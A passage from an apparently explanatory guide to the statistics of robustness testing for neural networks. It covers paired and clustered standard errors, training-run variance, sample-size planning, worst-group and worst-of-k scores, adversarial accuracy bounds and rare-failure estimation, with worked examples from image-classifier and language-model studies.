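Adding more versions soon stops helping. With 15 versions per image, the same 1,000 images are worth 1,875 independent results. Going from 15 to 75 versions adds only about 100, and no number of versions could raise the total above 1,000/0.5 = 2,000. Testing 2,000 images in 15 versions each would take less than half as many runs of the network as 1,000 images in 75 versions, and would give almost twice as much information about average accuracy. (More corruption types are still useful for finding out *which* ones do damage.)

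Miller measured how much this matters on three language-model tests. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the ordinary standard error was 0.86 points and the one that allowed for the shared problems was 1.62. The variance was therefore about 3.5 times as large, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10 per cent. The correlation varies too much between tests to assume a value, so evaluators should estimate it from their own results or use a method that doesn't require it.

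Resampling whole images is one such method, and the bootstrap above does this because it keeps all versions of an image in one row. An evaluator can also subtract the average of each image's 75 corrupted results from its clean result, then apply the ordinary standard-error formula to the 1,000 differences. If several images come from the same video or patient, the evaluator should resample whole videos or patients.

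*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error is 60 per cent too small, the correct interval is two and a half times as wide as the reported one. In July 2026, *evalci* (2026) described a program that handles pairs and clusters together, using statistical routines that are all decades old, according to the paper.

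When a language model chooses its words partly at random, its repeated answers to one question are also dependent, because they are versions of the same example. In Miller's worked case, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Averaging two answers per question then cuts the variance of the score by a third. Unlimited repetition could cut it by no more than two thirds, since the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated random draws of noise on the same image has the same limitation.

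### TEMPER

A recent experiment on language models shows how dependence can produce conflicting results. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) tested whether emotional wording makes models worse at maths and science questions. They took 900 problems from three existing tests: 400 from GSM8K (school maths), 300 from MultiArith (simpler arithmetic) and 200 from ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science). A program rewrote each problem in six emotional tones while keeping the numbers and relationships the same, producing 5,400 versions. One rewrite described a man's journey home as "revolting" and "nauseating", and a model that had correctly calculated his distance from home then gave the total distance he had driven. The researchers used automated checks, a second language model and human reviewers to look for rewrites that had altered the problem, and replaced those they found.

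Dokme and colleagues tested 18 models and summarised the accuracy loss as 2 to 10 percentage points, though the strongest models often lost less. For example, when prompted without step-by-step instructions, GPT-5.4 lost 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on ARC. Unemotional paraphrases of similar length changed accuracy by about 1 point on average, with no consistent direction, so rewording alone does not explain the losses. Descriptions of dirt and decay without emotion words lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points in the two models tested, so vivid, unpleasant content may contribute to the losses as well as emotion.

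For 14 of the models, the paper gives bootstrap intervals and McNemar p-values, all from tests with step-by-step prompting. Four of these results are enough to show the problem:

| Model | Test | Drop (points) | 95% interval | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 8.7 | 5.5 to 11.8 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 2.2 | 0.5 to 4.1 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC | 4.1 | −0.5 to 8.5 | 0.002 |
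| Llama-3.2-1B | ARC | 2.1 | −4.2 to 8.3 | 0.251 |

For Llama-3.2-3B on ARC, the interval includes zero but the p-value is very small, so the two results conflict. Dokme and colleagues say that McNemar's test can be more powerful (better at detecting a real difference) because it uses only discordant pairs. But the interval for a paired drop depends on the same pairs, and the two methods gave almost identical answers in the worked example.

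The number of problems suggests another explanation. ARC contributed 200 problems, so a drop of 4.1 points is a net loss of about 8 correct answers. With one pair per problem, χ² would be highest if the rewording made 8 correct answers wrong and corrected none. Even then, it would be about 8.2, with a p-value of 0.004, so 200 pairs could not have produced the reported 0.002.

Counting all six rewrites of each problem gives 1,200 pairs and a net loss of about 49. A p-value of 0.002 would then require about 250 discordant pairs, which is plausible. The standard error would be 1.3 points if the pairs were independent, but the bootstrap interval implies 2.3 points, so the variance is about three times as large. By the design-effect formula, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 among the six pairs from one problem. Some correlation is unavoidable because the six pairs share the same original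 answer. If that answer was wrong, none of them can count as a loss.

The paper does not state the pair counts, so this reconstruction could be wrong. But it also fits the last row of the table, where the interval would correspond to a p-value of about 0.5 instead of 0.251. The bootstrap resampled whole problems, so its intervals are the ones to trust. By that standard, the drop on ARC is significant for 12 of the 14 models, one fewer than the paper counts, and on GSM8K for 13. The main finding survives. (With so many tests, some correction for multiple comparisons is also advisable, as a later section explains.)

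### Comparing the drops of two models

Suppose we run the same test on a second classifier, B, and call the one in the worked example A. The noise makes 70 of B's correct answers wrong and 50 of its wrong answers correct, so B's drop is 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.1. Only A's drop is significant, but this doesn't show that B is more robust, because neither result measures the difference between the drops.

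That difference is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points. If the two classifiers' changes from clean to noisy were unrelated, its standard error would be √(0.89² + 1.09²) = 1.41 points, and the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8. The data would then be compatible with B losing slightly more accuracy than A.

Noise that makes an image hard for one classifier often makes it hard for the other too, and this shared difficulty cancels when one subtracts the drops. For each image, the evaluator should calculate

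(A clean − A noisy) − (B clean − B noisy),

where each term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these values is the difference in drops, and their standard deviation divided by √1,000 is its standard error. If the two classifiers' changes had a correlation of 0.6, the interval would narrow to between 0.2 and 3.8. The difference would be significant even though the separate intervals for A and B overlap. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally robust, either. For metrics without a formula, the bootstrap works in the same way if each row holds the results of both models.

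In TEMPER, DeepSeek-V3 lost 2.0 points on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, which was significant. GPT-4o lost 2.6 points, but Dokme and colleagues list its drop as not significant. Ranking the models by significance would make GPT-4o look more robust than DeepSeek-V3, although its measured loss was larger. The same p-value can result from having no effect or from a test too small to detect one. The next section covers how large a test has to be.

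### Variation between training runs

The intervals so far describe one trained network on different samples of test data. Training also involves chance, because a program usually starts some of the network's adjustable numbers at random values and shuffles the training examples. Training again with a different random seed, the number that determines these choices, produces a different network. Resampling test images does not show how much such networks would differ.

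In an early study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

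The average of such runs may describe none of them well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 networks as two groups, one that made some use of sentence structure and another that relied mostly on which words the sentences shared. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the groups occupy separate regions of low training error. Plotting the score of every run will show such a split, which a mean and standard deviation can hide.

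D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Clean accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard deviation was smaller for other changes, at 0.8 points for altered contrast and 0.3 for altered brightness. A run's clean accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on corrupted images. For one network tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the sampling error at 19.7 per cent is only about 0.2 points. The usual interval reflects only that error, so it would badly understate how much the accuracy of a newly trained ResNet-50 might differ.

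Not all variation between measured scores reflects real differences between networks. On a finite test set, one run may happen to get a few more borderline images right without being better on new images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the two by training a small image classifier 60,000 times. For each test image i, he found the share of runs εᵢ that misclassified it. If the runs' errors on different images were independent, the variance of their test scores would be

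(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Variation between runs beyond what the formula predicts is evidence of real differences in accuracy. The measured standard deviation was 0.149 points and the formula predicted 0.145, which left a real standard deviation of only about 0.03 points. Picking a lucky seed therefore gave almost no benefit on new images, and the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

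Accuracy varied more between runs when the inputs changed. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.071 on ImageNetV2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. With that last spread, a group of 50 runs will typically contain two networks whose accuracies on drawings differ by more than a point. These differences are much smaller than those McCoy and colleagues found, but they also support the conclusion that runs that are nearly equal on clean data can differ in robustness. The formula also shows that independent errors on the test images cannot explain the older pixelation result. Since εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) is at most 0.25, such errors on 50,000 images can produce a standard deviation of no more than 0.22 points, far below the 2.4 that D'Amour and colleagues measured.

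The error range should include training variation when the claim is about a training method rather than a single trained network. A hospital about to install one trained network needs only the test-sampling interval for that network. To claim that a training method makes networks more robust, a researcher needs several runs of each method, because the drop in one run, even if measured perfectly, does little to predict the drop in another.

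Suppose the team in the worked example trains its classifier five times and measures drops of 4.0, 2.8, 5.5, 3.1 and 4.6 points on the same 1,000 images. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.1, so training contributes 1.1/√5 = 0.49 points to the standard error of the mean. Combining this with the test-sampling error of 0.89 gives a standard error of √(0.89² + 0.49²) = 1.02 points and an approximate interval from 2.0 to 6.0. This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because random variation in how each run classifies borderline images is counted in both terms, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Training 50 networks instead of five would shrink the training term to about 0.16 points but leave most of the test-sampling error, since all the networks are tested on the same 1,000 images.

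## Deciding how many test examples are needed

The number of test examples needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to detect a performance drop of a certain size or measure the drop to within a certain margin. For example, a team may need to detect a 2-point drop in accuracy under noise because it would reject a model update with that drop. If the team has to tell a customer how many extra errors to expect, it needs to measure the drop to within a narrow margin, which usually takes more examples.

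### From the smallest drop that matters to a number of pairs

Power is the probability that a test gives a statistically significant result when the drop really has a stated size. Evaluators usually aim for 80 per cent. At the 5 per cent level, a measured drop is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true drop were exactly that large, about half of all samples would fall short of the limit. For 80 per cent of samples to reach it, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Since the standard error is √(v/n), the number of pairs is

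n = 2.80² × v / drop² = 7.85 × v / drop².

Here v is the variance across pairs when each pair is scored +1 for a broken answer, −1 for a repaired answer and 0 for no change. It equals the share of discordant pairs minus drop², so for small drops it is nearly equal to that share. To detect a 2-point drop when 8 per cent of pairs are discordant, the evaluator needs 7.85 × 0.08/0.02² = 1,570 pairs.

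If the test set already exists, the same relation gives the minimum detectable drop, 2.80 × √(v/n). For the previous section's 1,000 images with 80 discordant pairs, this is 2.5 points. If the true drop were 2 points, that test would miss it about 40% of the time.

An interval that extends w to either side of the measured drop requires 3.84 × v/w² pairs. With 8 per cent discordant pairs, a margin of 1 point requires about 3,070 pairs and a margin of half a point about 12,300. The 1,570 pairs needed to detect a 2-point drop give a margin of 1.4 points. A measured drop of 2.0 points would then have an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, which is enough to show that the drop is real but not to estimate its size precisely.

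With two separate sets, at 90 and 88 per cent accuracy, v is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.196, and the evaluator needs about 3,840 examples in each set. The evaluator must therefore collect and label 7,680 examples instead of 1,570. Pairing needs far fewer examples because 92 per cent of the paired images give the same result in both versions and add almost nothing to the variance, whereas every image in two separate sets contributes to it. Each paired image also needs only one label for both versions.

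*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models that had answered the same questions. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala compared models rather than clean and changed inputs, but the formula is the same. To check the formula, Kotawala took three of the comparisons, drew the recommended number of questions 1,000 times, and found a power between 80 and 83 per cent.

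A common shortcut is to multiply the sample size from a calculator for separate sets by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the paired results. Kotawala warns that this gives half the right number if the calculator's formula includes the variance of only one set. With accuracies of 65 and 60 per cent and r = 0.3, the test needs 1,028 pairs, but the faulty formula gives 515. Setting r to zero reveals the mistake, because the result should then be about 1,470 per set, not 736.

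The discordant share is usually unknown before the test. If a pilot with 200 images produces 16 discordant pairs, the estimated share is 8 per cent, but the interval runs from about 5 to 13 per cent, so the full test could need between 1,000 and 2,500 pairs. Unlabelled data can provide an upper limit, because a pair can be discordant only if the network's output changed. If 10 per cent of outputs change, 1,960 pairs are enough to detect a 2-point drop.

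The drop in the formula should be the smallest one that would affect a decision, chosen before the test. Using the measured drop instead doesn't make a weak result stronger. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049, but detecting a gap of that size reliably would take about twice as many questions. The same is true of any result that only just reaches significance, because (1.96/2.80)² is about one half. Testing many drops at once also raises the number of examples needed. Kotawala calculates that 40 comparisons with the strictest common correction need 2.11 times as many examples.

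### Two recent designs

Small tests are still common in research on language models, where each answer can be expensive. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) compared accepting a model's first answer with several ways of checking and replacing it, and one of its tests used 60 school maths problems. An exact paired test needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, because the probability that coin tosses all land the same way is 6.3 per cent for five tosses and 3.1 per cent for six. Six out of 60 is 10 percentage points, so no smaller measured improvement could be significant.

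| True improvement (points) | Power with 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 157 |
| 10 | 56% | 78 |
| 15 | 90% | 52 |

Sethi calls effects below 10 points unreachable, which is slightly too strong, since a true 5-point effect will sometimes produce six changes by chance. But the table is optimistic because it assumes that no answer gets worse. If 8 per cent of results changed for a net gain of 5 points, about 250 tasks would be needed instead of 157, according to the formula above.

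Sethi also found that the model's first answer was wrong on only four of the 60 problems. A method that replaces only wrong answers could therefore improve at most four results, but the test required six, so even a perfect method would have failed. The same check applies to a defence against noise and takes no extra effort. If the undefended network makes only four errors on the noisy test set, that set is too easy to show that the defence repairs errors.

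Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, used 150 questions per test to compare methods such as self-criticism with repeated sampling at equal cost. Across 28 paired comparisons, the standard error of the difference ranged from 1.3 to 3.2 points, with a median of 2.6. Mirzaei concludes that the design can typically identify differences of five to six points. A measured difference becomes significant at about that size (1.96 × 2.6 = 5.1), but the test would miss a true difference of 5.1 points half the time. For 80 per cent power, the true difference must be 2.80 × 2.6 = 7.3 points. Detecting a 2-point difference with the same power and variance would take about 2,000 questions, and GSM8K, one of the two sources of questions, has only 1,319 in its test set.

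### The worst of many small groups

The more groups there are, and the smaller they are, the further noise pushes the lowest score below the true worst-group accuracy. If a network is truly 80 per cent accurate in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 examples, the standard error of each group's score is 5.7 points. The lowest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true value, so the evaluator should expect to measure a worst-group accuracy near 69 per cent. The best and worst scores would be about 21 points apart, although the network's true accuracy is the same in every group.

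This can make worst-group accuracy appear to fall even when the network is perfectly robust. With 500 examples per group in the clean set, the expected lowest accuracy is about 77 per cent. If the changed set has only 50 per group, the expected figure is 7 or 8 points lower. Worst-group scores are therefore comparable only between sets with similar group sizes.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling noise inflates several common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest. For the variance between groups, the correction is simple:

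true variance = expected observed variance − average squared standard error.

If the 20 groups' accuracies had a standard deviation of 8 points, their variance would be 64. Subtracting the variance due to sampling noise, 5.7² or about 32, leaves about 32, so the true standard deviation is also about 5.7 points. Bootstrap intervals need a further correction because each resample adds noise that widens the spread between groups. On a widely used income dataset, the uncorrected measures showed significant performance differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

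The most direct remedy is to collect more examples from the small groups. In the earlier clinic example, 10 per cent of patients are children, and accuracy is 94 per cent for adults and 80 per cent for children. A random sample of 1,000 patients would include about 100 children, and their accuracy would have a standard error of 4 points. Testing 500 adults and 500 children reduces it to 1.8 points. The evaluator must then weight the groups by their real proportions to get overall accuracy, and its standard error rises only from 0.8 to 1.0 points. Another remedy is to use half the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy. In the example with 20 equal groups, the second measurement would average 80 per cent, the true value.

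When more data are unavailable, a shrinkage estimate can help. *SureMap* (2024), a paper on measuring performance by group, sets out the trade-off: separate group averages are unbiased but noisy, while giving every group the overall average is biased but much less noisy. Shrinkage combines the two:

estimate = w × group's accuracy + (1 − w) × overall accuracy,

where w is the true variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's squared standard error. With the figures above, w is 32/(32 + 32) = 0.5. A group measured at 69 per cent would get an estimate of 74.5 if the overall accuracy is 80. A larger group has a smaller standard error, so its estimate stays closer to its own score.

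*Shrink Responsibly* (2026), which covers such methods in economics, estimates that shrinkage reduced the mean squared error of school-quality estimates by 24 per cent for elementary schools and 55 per cent for middle schools. These improvements are averages over all groups, but shrinkage also moves a small group's score towards the overall average when the network really is bad on that group, which is what worst-group accuracy is supposed to reveal. It is safer to report the unshrunk score and its interval as well, and to treat a low score in a small group as a reason to collect more data.

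### Sample sizes for regression metrics

The formula for pairs also works for mean absolute error if v is the variance of the change in absolute error from the clean to the changed version of each input. If those changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 gigawatts, detecting a rise of 0.2 gigawatts takes 7.85 × 1.5²/0.2², or about 440 pairs.

For a natural shift without pairs, the evaluator may instead want to estimate performance on the new data precisely. In *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020) calculate the number of patients needed to estimate each of four quantities and recommend using the largest of the four numbers. The table shows their figures for a model that predicts blood pressure, with an R-squared of 0.5 and an outcome variance of 400. SE is the standard error that gives the desired margin of error.

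| Quantity | Formula | Margin | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 4R²(1 − R²)²/SE² | 0.05 | 769 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | outcome variance × (1 − R²)/SE² | 5 mmHg | 31 |
| Calibration slope (true slope 1) | (1 − R²)/(SE² × R²) + 1 | 0.1 | 386 |
| Spread of the errors | from the chi-squared distribution | 10% | 235 |

The study therefore needs 769 patients. Archer and colleagues describe the last margin as applying to the variance of the errors, but their formula takes a square root. The 10 per cent therefore applies to the standard deviation of the errors, which equals the RMSE if the network is unbiased.

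*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* applies the method to a machine-learning model that predicts the intensity of back pain from brain scans and other signals. Its first validation had only 53 participants, so the interval for R-squared ran from 0.20 to 0.60. A new study would need 886 participants to estimate R-squared and at most 258 to estimate any of the other quantities.

These calculations require a guess at the model's performance on the new data, which the study is meant to measure. Archer and colleagues suggest starting from the published R-squared and also trying a value 0.1 lower. For a model of children's body composition, lowering the assumed value from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the number of test examples needed to estimate R-squared from 56 to 197. If the evaluator expects a serious shift, even lower values are worth trying.

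The figure of 235 also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. When a few errors are very large, the RMSE varies more between samples because it depends on how many of those errors each sample includes. The required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to (κ − 1)/2, where κ is the kurtosis. For errors centred on zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power of the errors divided by the square of their average square. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which gives a factor of 1.

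An earlier example had bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 5, and one prediction in 100 moved by a further 50. The kurtosis is about 27, so the factor is 13 and the evaluator needs about 3,100 examples instead of 235. About 9 per cent of samples of 235 would contain none of the large errors and would give an RMSE near 5, when the true value is 7.1. Mean absolute error doesn't square the errors, so it needs less than three times as many examples as it would if all the errors followed a bell curve. Because a change to the inputs may itself produce the large errors, a pilot on clean data alone can lead the evaluator to choose far too few examples.

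### More examples or more conditions

A very large test set can still support only a narrow claim. For example, a network's true accuracy might vary across hospitals of a given kind, with a mean of 86 per cent and a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. To estimate that mean, an evaluator tests the network at a random sample of these hospitals.

| Hospitals | Scans at each | Total scans | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
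|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Collecting ten times as many scans from the same four hospitals barely reduces the margin of error, while spreading the original 4,000 scans over 16 hospitals cuts it by almost two thirds. The margins for four hospitals are wider than 1.96 standard errors because four values give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy varies between hospitals. Data from one hospital give no information about this variation. Even if the evaluator knew the average accuracy exactly, accuracy at the next hospital could easily be 8 points above or below it.

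Kotawala found the same problem in MMLU-Pro, a language-model test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models in the ranking differed by 6.6 points, largely because of particular subjects. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 once the design effect is used to account for the similarity of results within a subject.

That larger number applies if the test gains more subjects of the same size, for about 16 in all. Adding questions to the existing 14 subjects might never be enough, because at the estimated correlation of 0.036 they can't give more information than 14/0.036, or about 390, independent questions. With so few subjects the correlation is uncertain, and at the low end of Kotawala's range, 0.021, the limit would be about 670, which would be enough. A claim about these 14 subjects alone doesn't need this correction, so 432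 questions would be enough for it.

Corruption types are harder to treat this way because researchers choose them instead of drawing them at random from everything that can happen to an image. An interval calculated from 15 corruptions is therefore not guaranteed to apply to a sixteenth. Laugros and colleagues found that drops on related corruptions tend to be correlated, so a team learns more about unseen conditions by adding one corruption of a new kind than by adding another blur or another 10,000 photographs.

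## Estimating rare failures and worst cases

An average score can be high even when almost every input fails under some change. Suppose random noise makes a network misclassify a photograph 1 per cent of the time. The network classifies the photograph correctly on all of k independent draws of noise with probability 0.99^k, which is 90 per cent for 10 draws and 37 per cent for 100. Worst-of-k accuracy is stricter than an average because it counts a test example as right only if the network is right on all k of its changed versions.

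The result depends on k and on how the failures are spread across images. Both networks in the table have an average accuracy of 99 per cent. Network A has a 1 per cent chance of failing on each draw for any image, while network B always fails on the same 1 per cent of images.

| Draws per image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

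A worst-of-k score cannot be interpreted without its k, and scores with different k are not comparable. Worst-group accuracy is a different measure because it takes the worst group of examples instead of the worst version of each example.

### Worst-of-k scoring on video frames

Neighbouring video frames provide small changes without any programming. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) chose one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos and took up to ten frames before it and ten after, covering about 0.3 seconds either way. Four expert reviewers removed frames that had a wrong label or looked clearly different from the anchor, which left a median of 20 per video. The clean score is accuracy on the anchors, and the changed score is the share of videos for which the network classifies every similar frame correctly.

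| ResNet-50, by training data | Video set | Anchor frame (%) | Worst frame (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| ImageNet, then video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet only | YTBB-Robust | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet, then video frames | YTBB-Robust | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 |

Training on video frames made the network much more accurate but did not reduce the drop on the first set. An earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which used a less strict measure over the same time window, found a loss of only about 3 points for the best classifiers.

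Twenty neighbouring frames are far from independent. A network with 67.5 per cent accuracy got all 20 right 52.5 per cent of the time, but would have done so less than 0.1 per cent of the time if the frames were independent. Worst-of-k scoring is also sensitive to wrong labels. If 1 per cent of frames were mislabelled at random, a perfect network would fail on 18 per cent of the videos. The human review lowered the measured drop of one network by 1.8 points on the first set and 1.1 on the second.

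Taori and colleagues used the same video sets and scoring in the tests where adversarially trained models beat the trend. Among the models trained on extra data, only EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) was both highly accurate and well above the trend, by 2.4 points on the first set and 7.4 on the second.

### Adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy at a limit ε is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly at every input within distance ε of the original, rather than at only k of those inputs. A common choice of distance lets every pixel value change by up to ε. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 also measures adversarial robustness at a fixed maximum change.

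Random draws reveal little about this worst case because their effects on different pixels mostly cancel. Suppose a network's margin is the sum of 150,000 pixel values, each with a plus or minus sign. Changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the margin by 150,000ε. If each pixel instead changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the margin typically changes by about 224ε, roughly 670 times less. Real networks aren't simple sums, but similar cancellation helps explain why they can cope with random noise and still fail under attack.

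Evaluators look for such changes with attacks, which are programs that search the permitted region for a failure. Every failure an attack finds is real, but an attack can miss failures that exist. The measured adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value for those test examples, and a stronger attack can lower it.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, shows how much the search matters. Its main table covers CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 (written 8/255). The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. In April 2026 the top entry had 93.68 per cent clean accuracy and 73.71 per cent adversarial accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes that entry.

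The second entry, a modified version of the first, scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack and would have led the table. Other attacks brought it down to 73.10. Another network fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent, and one near the bottom from 18.50 to 7.40. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest value anyone has found, which is the right policy, but a network that few people have tried to break may still look better than it is. (A network with ordinary training scored 94.78 per cent on clean pictures and 0 under attack.)

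A formal proof gives a lower bound on adversarial accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. For one small network on the leaderboard, a formal method proves that at least 32.24 per cent of the test pictures are safe, and the network still classifies 32.64 per cent correctly under AutoAttack. Its true adversarial accuracy on those pictures therefore lies between these values. Few networks allow such a narrow range, and achieving it here meant accepting a clean accuracy of only 44.73 per cent.

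### Exact intervals and the rule of three

When failures are random and rare, the usual interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is unreliable. With 2 failures in 1,000 trials it runs from −0.08 to 0.48 per cent, and with no failures it has zero width. A Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a test would have a 2.5 per cent chance of producing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower end is the rate at which it would have the same chance of producing that number or more. For 2 failures in 1,000 trials, this interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72 per cent.

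The choice of formula hardly matters when the score is far from 0 or 100 per cent. The score of 52.5 in the table above comes from 1,109 videos. Shankar and colleagues give it a Clopper-Pearson interval of 49.5 to 55.5 per cent, and the ordinary formula gives 49.6 to 55.4.

If a network fails with probability p on each trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 random trials without a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent. The two-sided 95 per cent Clopper-Pearson interval leaves 2.5 per cent in the upper tail, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n, or 0.12 per cent. The same bounds apply to a network that predicts quantities if the evaluator counts an error above some tolerance as a failure.

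Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A test planned to allow one failure needs 4.7 million. A network with a true rate of one in three million is well below that limit, yet it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in three million trials, and so failing the test that allows no failures. To pass that test 95 per cent of the time, a network would need a true rate of about one in 58 million.

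The trials have to be independent random draws from the population the claim covers. A test on 3,000 noisy copies of one photograph supports a claim only about that photograph. Similarly, 3,000 frames from ten videos count as far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For one clean input and a chosen distribution of changes, it works as follows:

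1. Give each changed input a score for how close it is to failure: the highest raw score of any other class, minus that of the network's original answer. A score of zero or more is a failure.
2. Draw N random changes and keep the 10 per cent with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the first level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again. Move each copy by many small random steps, and reject any step that would take it below the level. The steps follow rules that keep the copies distributed like random changes above that level.
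4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever higher levels. When the next level would exceed zero, set it to zero and record the share of samples that reach it.
5. Multiply the shares from all the rounds.

Eleven rounds with a share of 0.1 and a final round with 0.4 give an estimated failure probability of 0.1¹¹ × 0.4, or four in a trillion. Plain sampling would produce one such failure in 250 billion draws on average. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps per copy, splitting runs the network a little over 100 million times. If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the program stops once the running product falls below a preset minimum and returns an estimate of zero.

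Webb and colleagues first tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that, of 500 properties of this network, 172 could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the 172. By the rule of three, ten billion draws without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to three in ten billion. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, and plain sampling about 3 minutes.

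They also tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. The estimates agreed with plain sampling when failures were common enough for plain sampling to find. Plain sampling can't check the estimates for rarer failures, but those estimates varied little between runs and stabilized as the number of steps grew. This is encouraging, though repeated runs could all miss the same isolated group of failures.

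Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier while it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures under changes of up to 0.2 became rarer, but failures under changes of up to 0.3 became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. This would have been less clear from recording only whether each image passed or failed.

All these probabilities depend on the distribution of changes the evaluator assumes. Webb and colleagues drew changes uniformly from the permitted region, so their estimates measure the share of that region's volume in which the network fails. They equal the failure rate in use only if real disturbances follow the same distribution. Rare-event estimates are especially sensitive to this assumption. For example, if a system fails when normally distributed sensor noise exceeds five standard deviations in one direction,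 it fails about three times in ten million. If the noise's standard deviation is really 25 per cent larger, the same threshold is only four standard deviations away, and failures are 110 times as common. Webb and colleagues also warn that an adversary may find failures in a region so small that their method would never reach it.

### A test instead of an estimate

In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) reduce the work by testing only whether a network's failure probability exceeds a critical probability. The evaluator chooses this critical probability, say one in ten billion, and an accepted risk of wrongly certifying a network that exceeds it, say 1 per cent.

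The procedure needs as few as two samples. At each step it removes the sample furthest from failure, replaces it with a copy of another, and moves the copy randomly, never letting it get further from failure than the removed sample was. The network is certified only if m steps pass without all the samples becoming failures. With two samples and a true failure probability of one in ten billion, both samples become failures after about 46 steps on average. They take more than 64 steps only about 1 per cent of the time, so m is set to 64 to keep the chance of certifying such a network at about that level.

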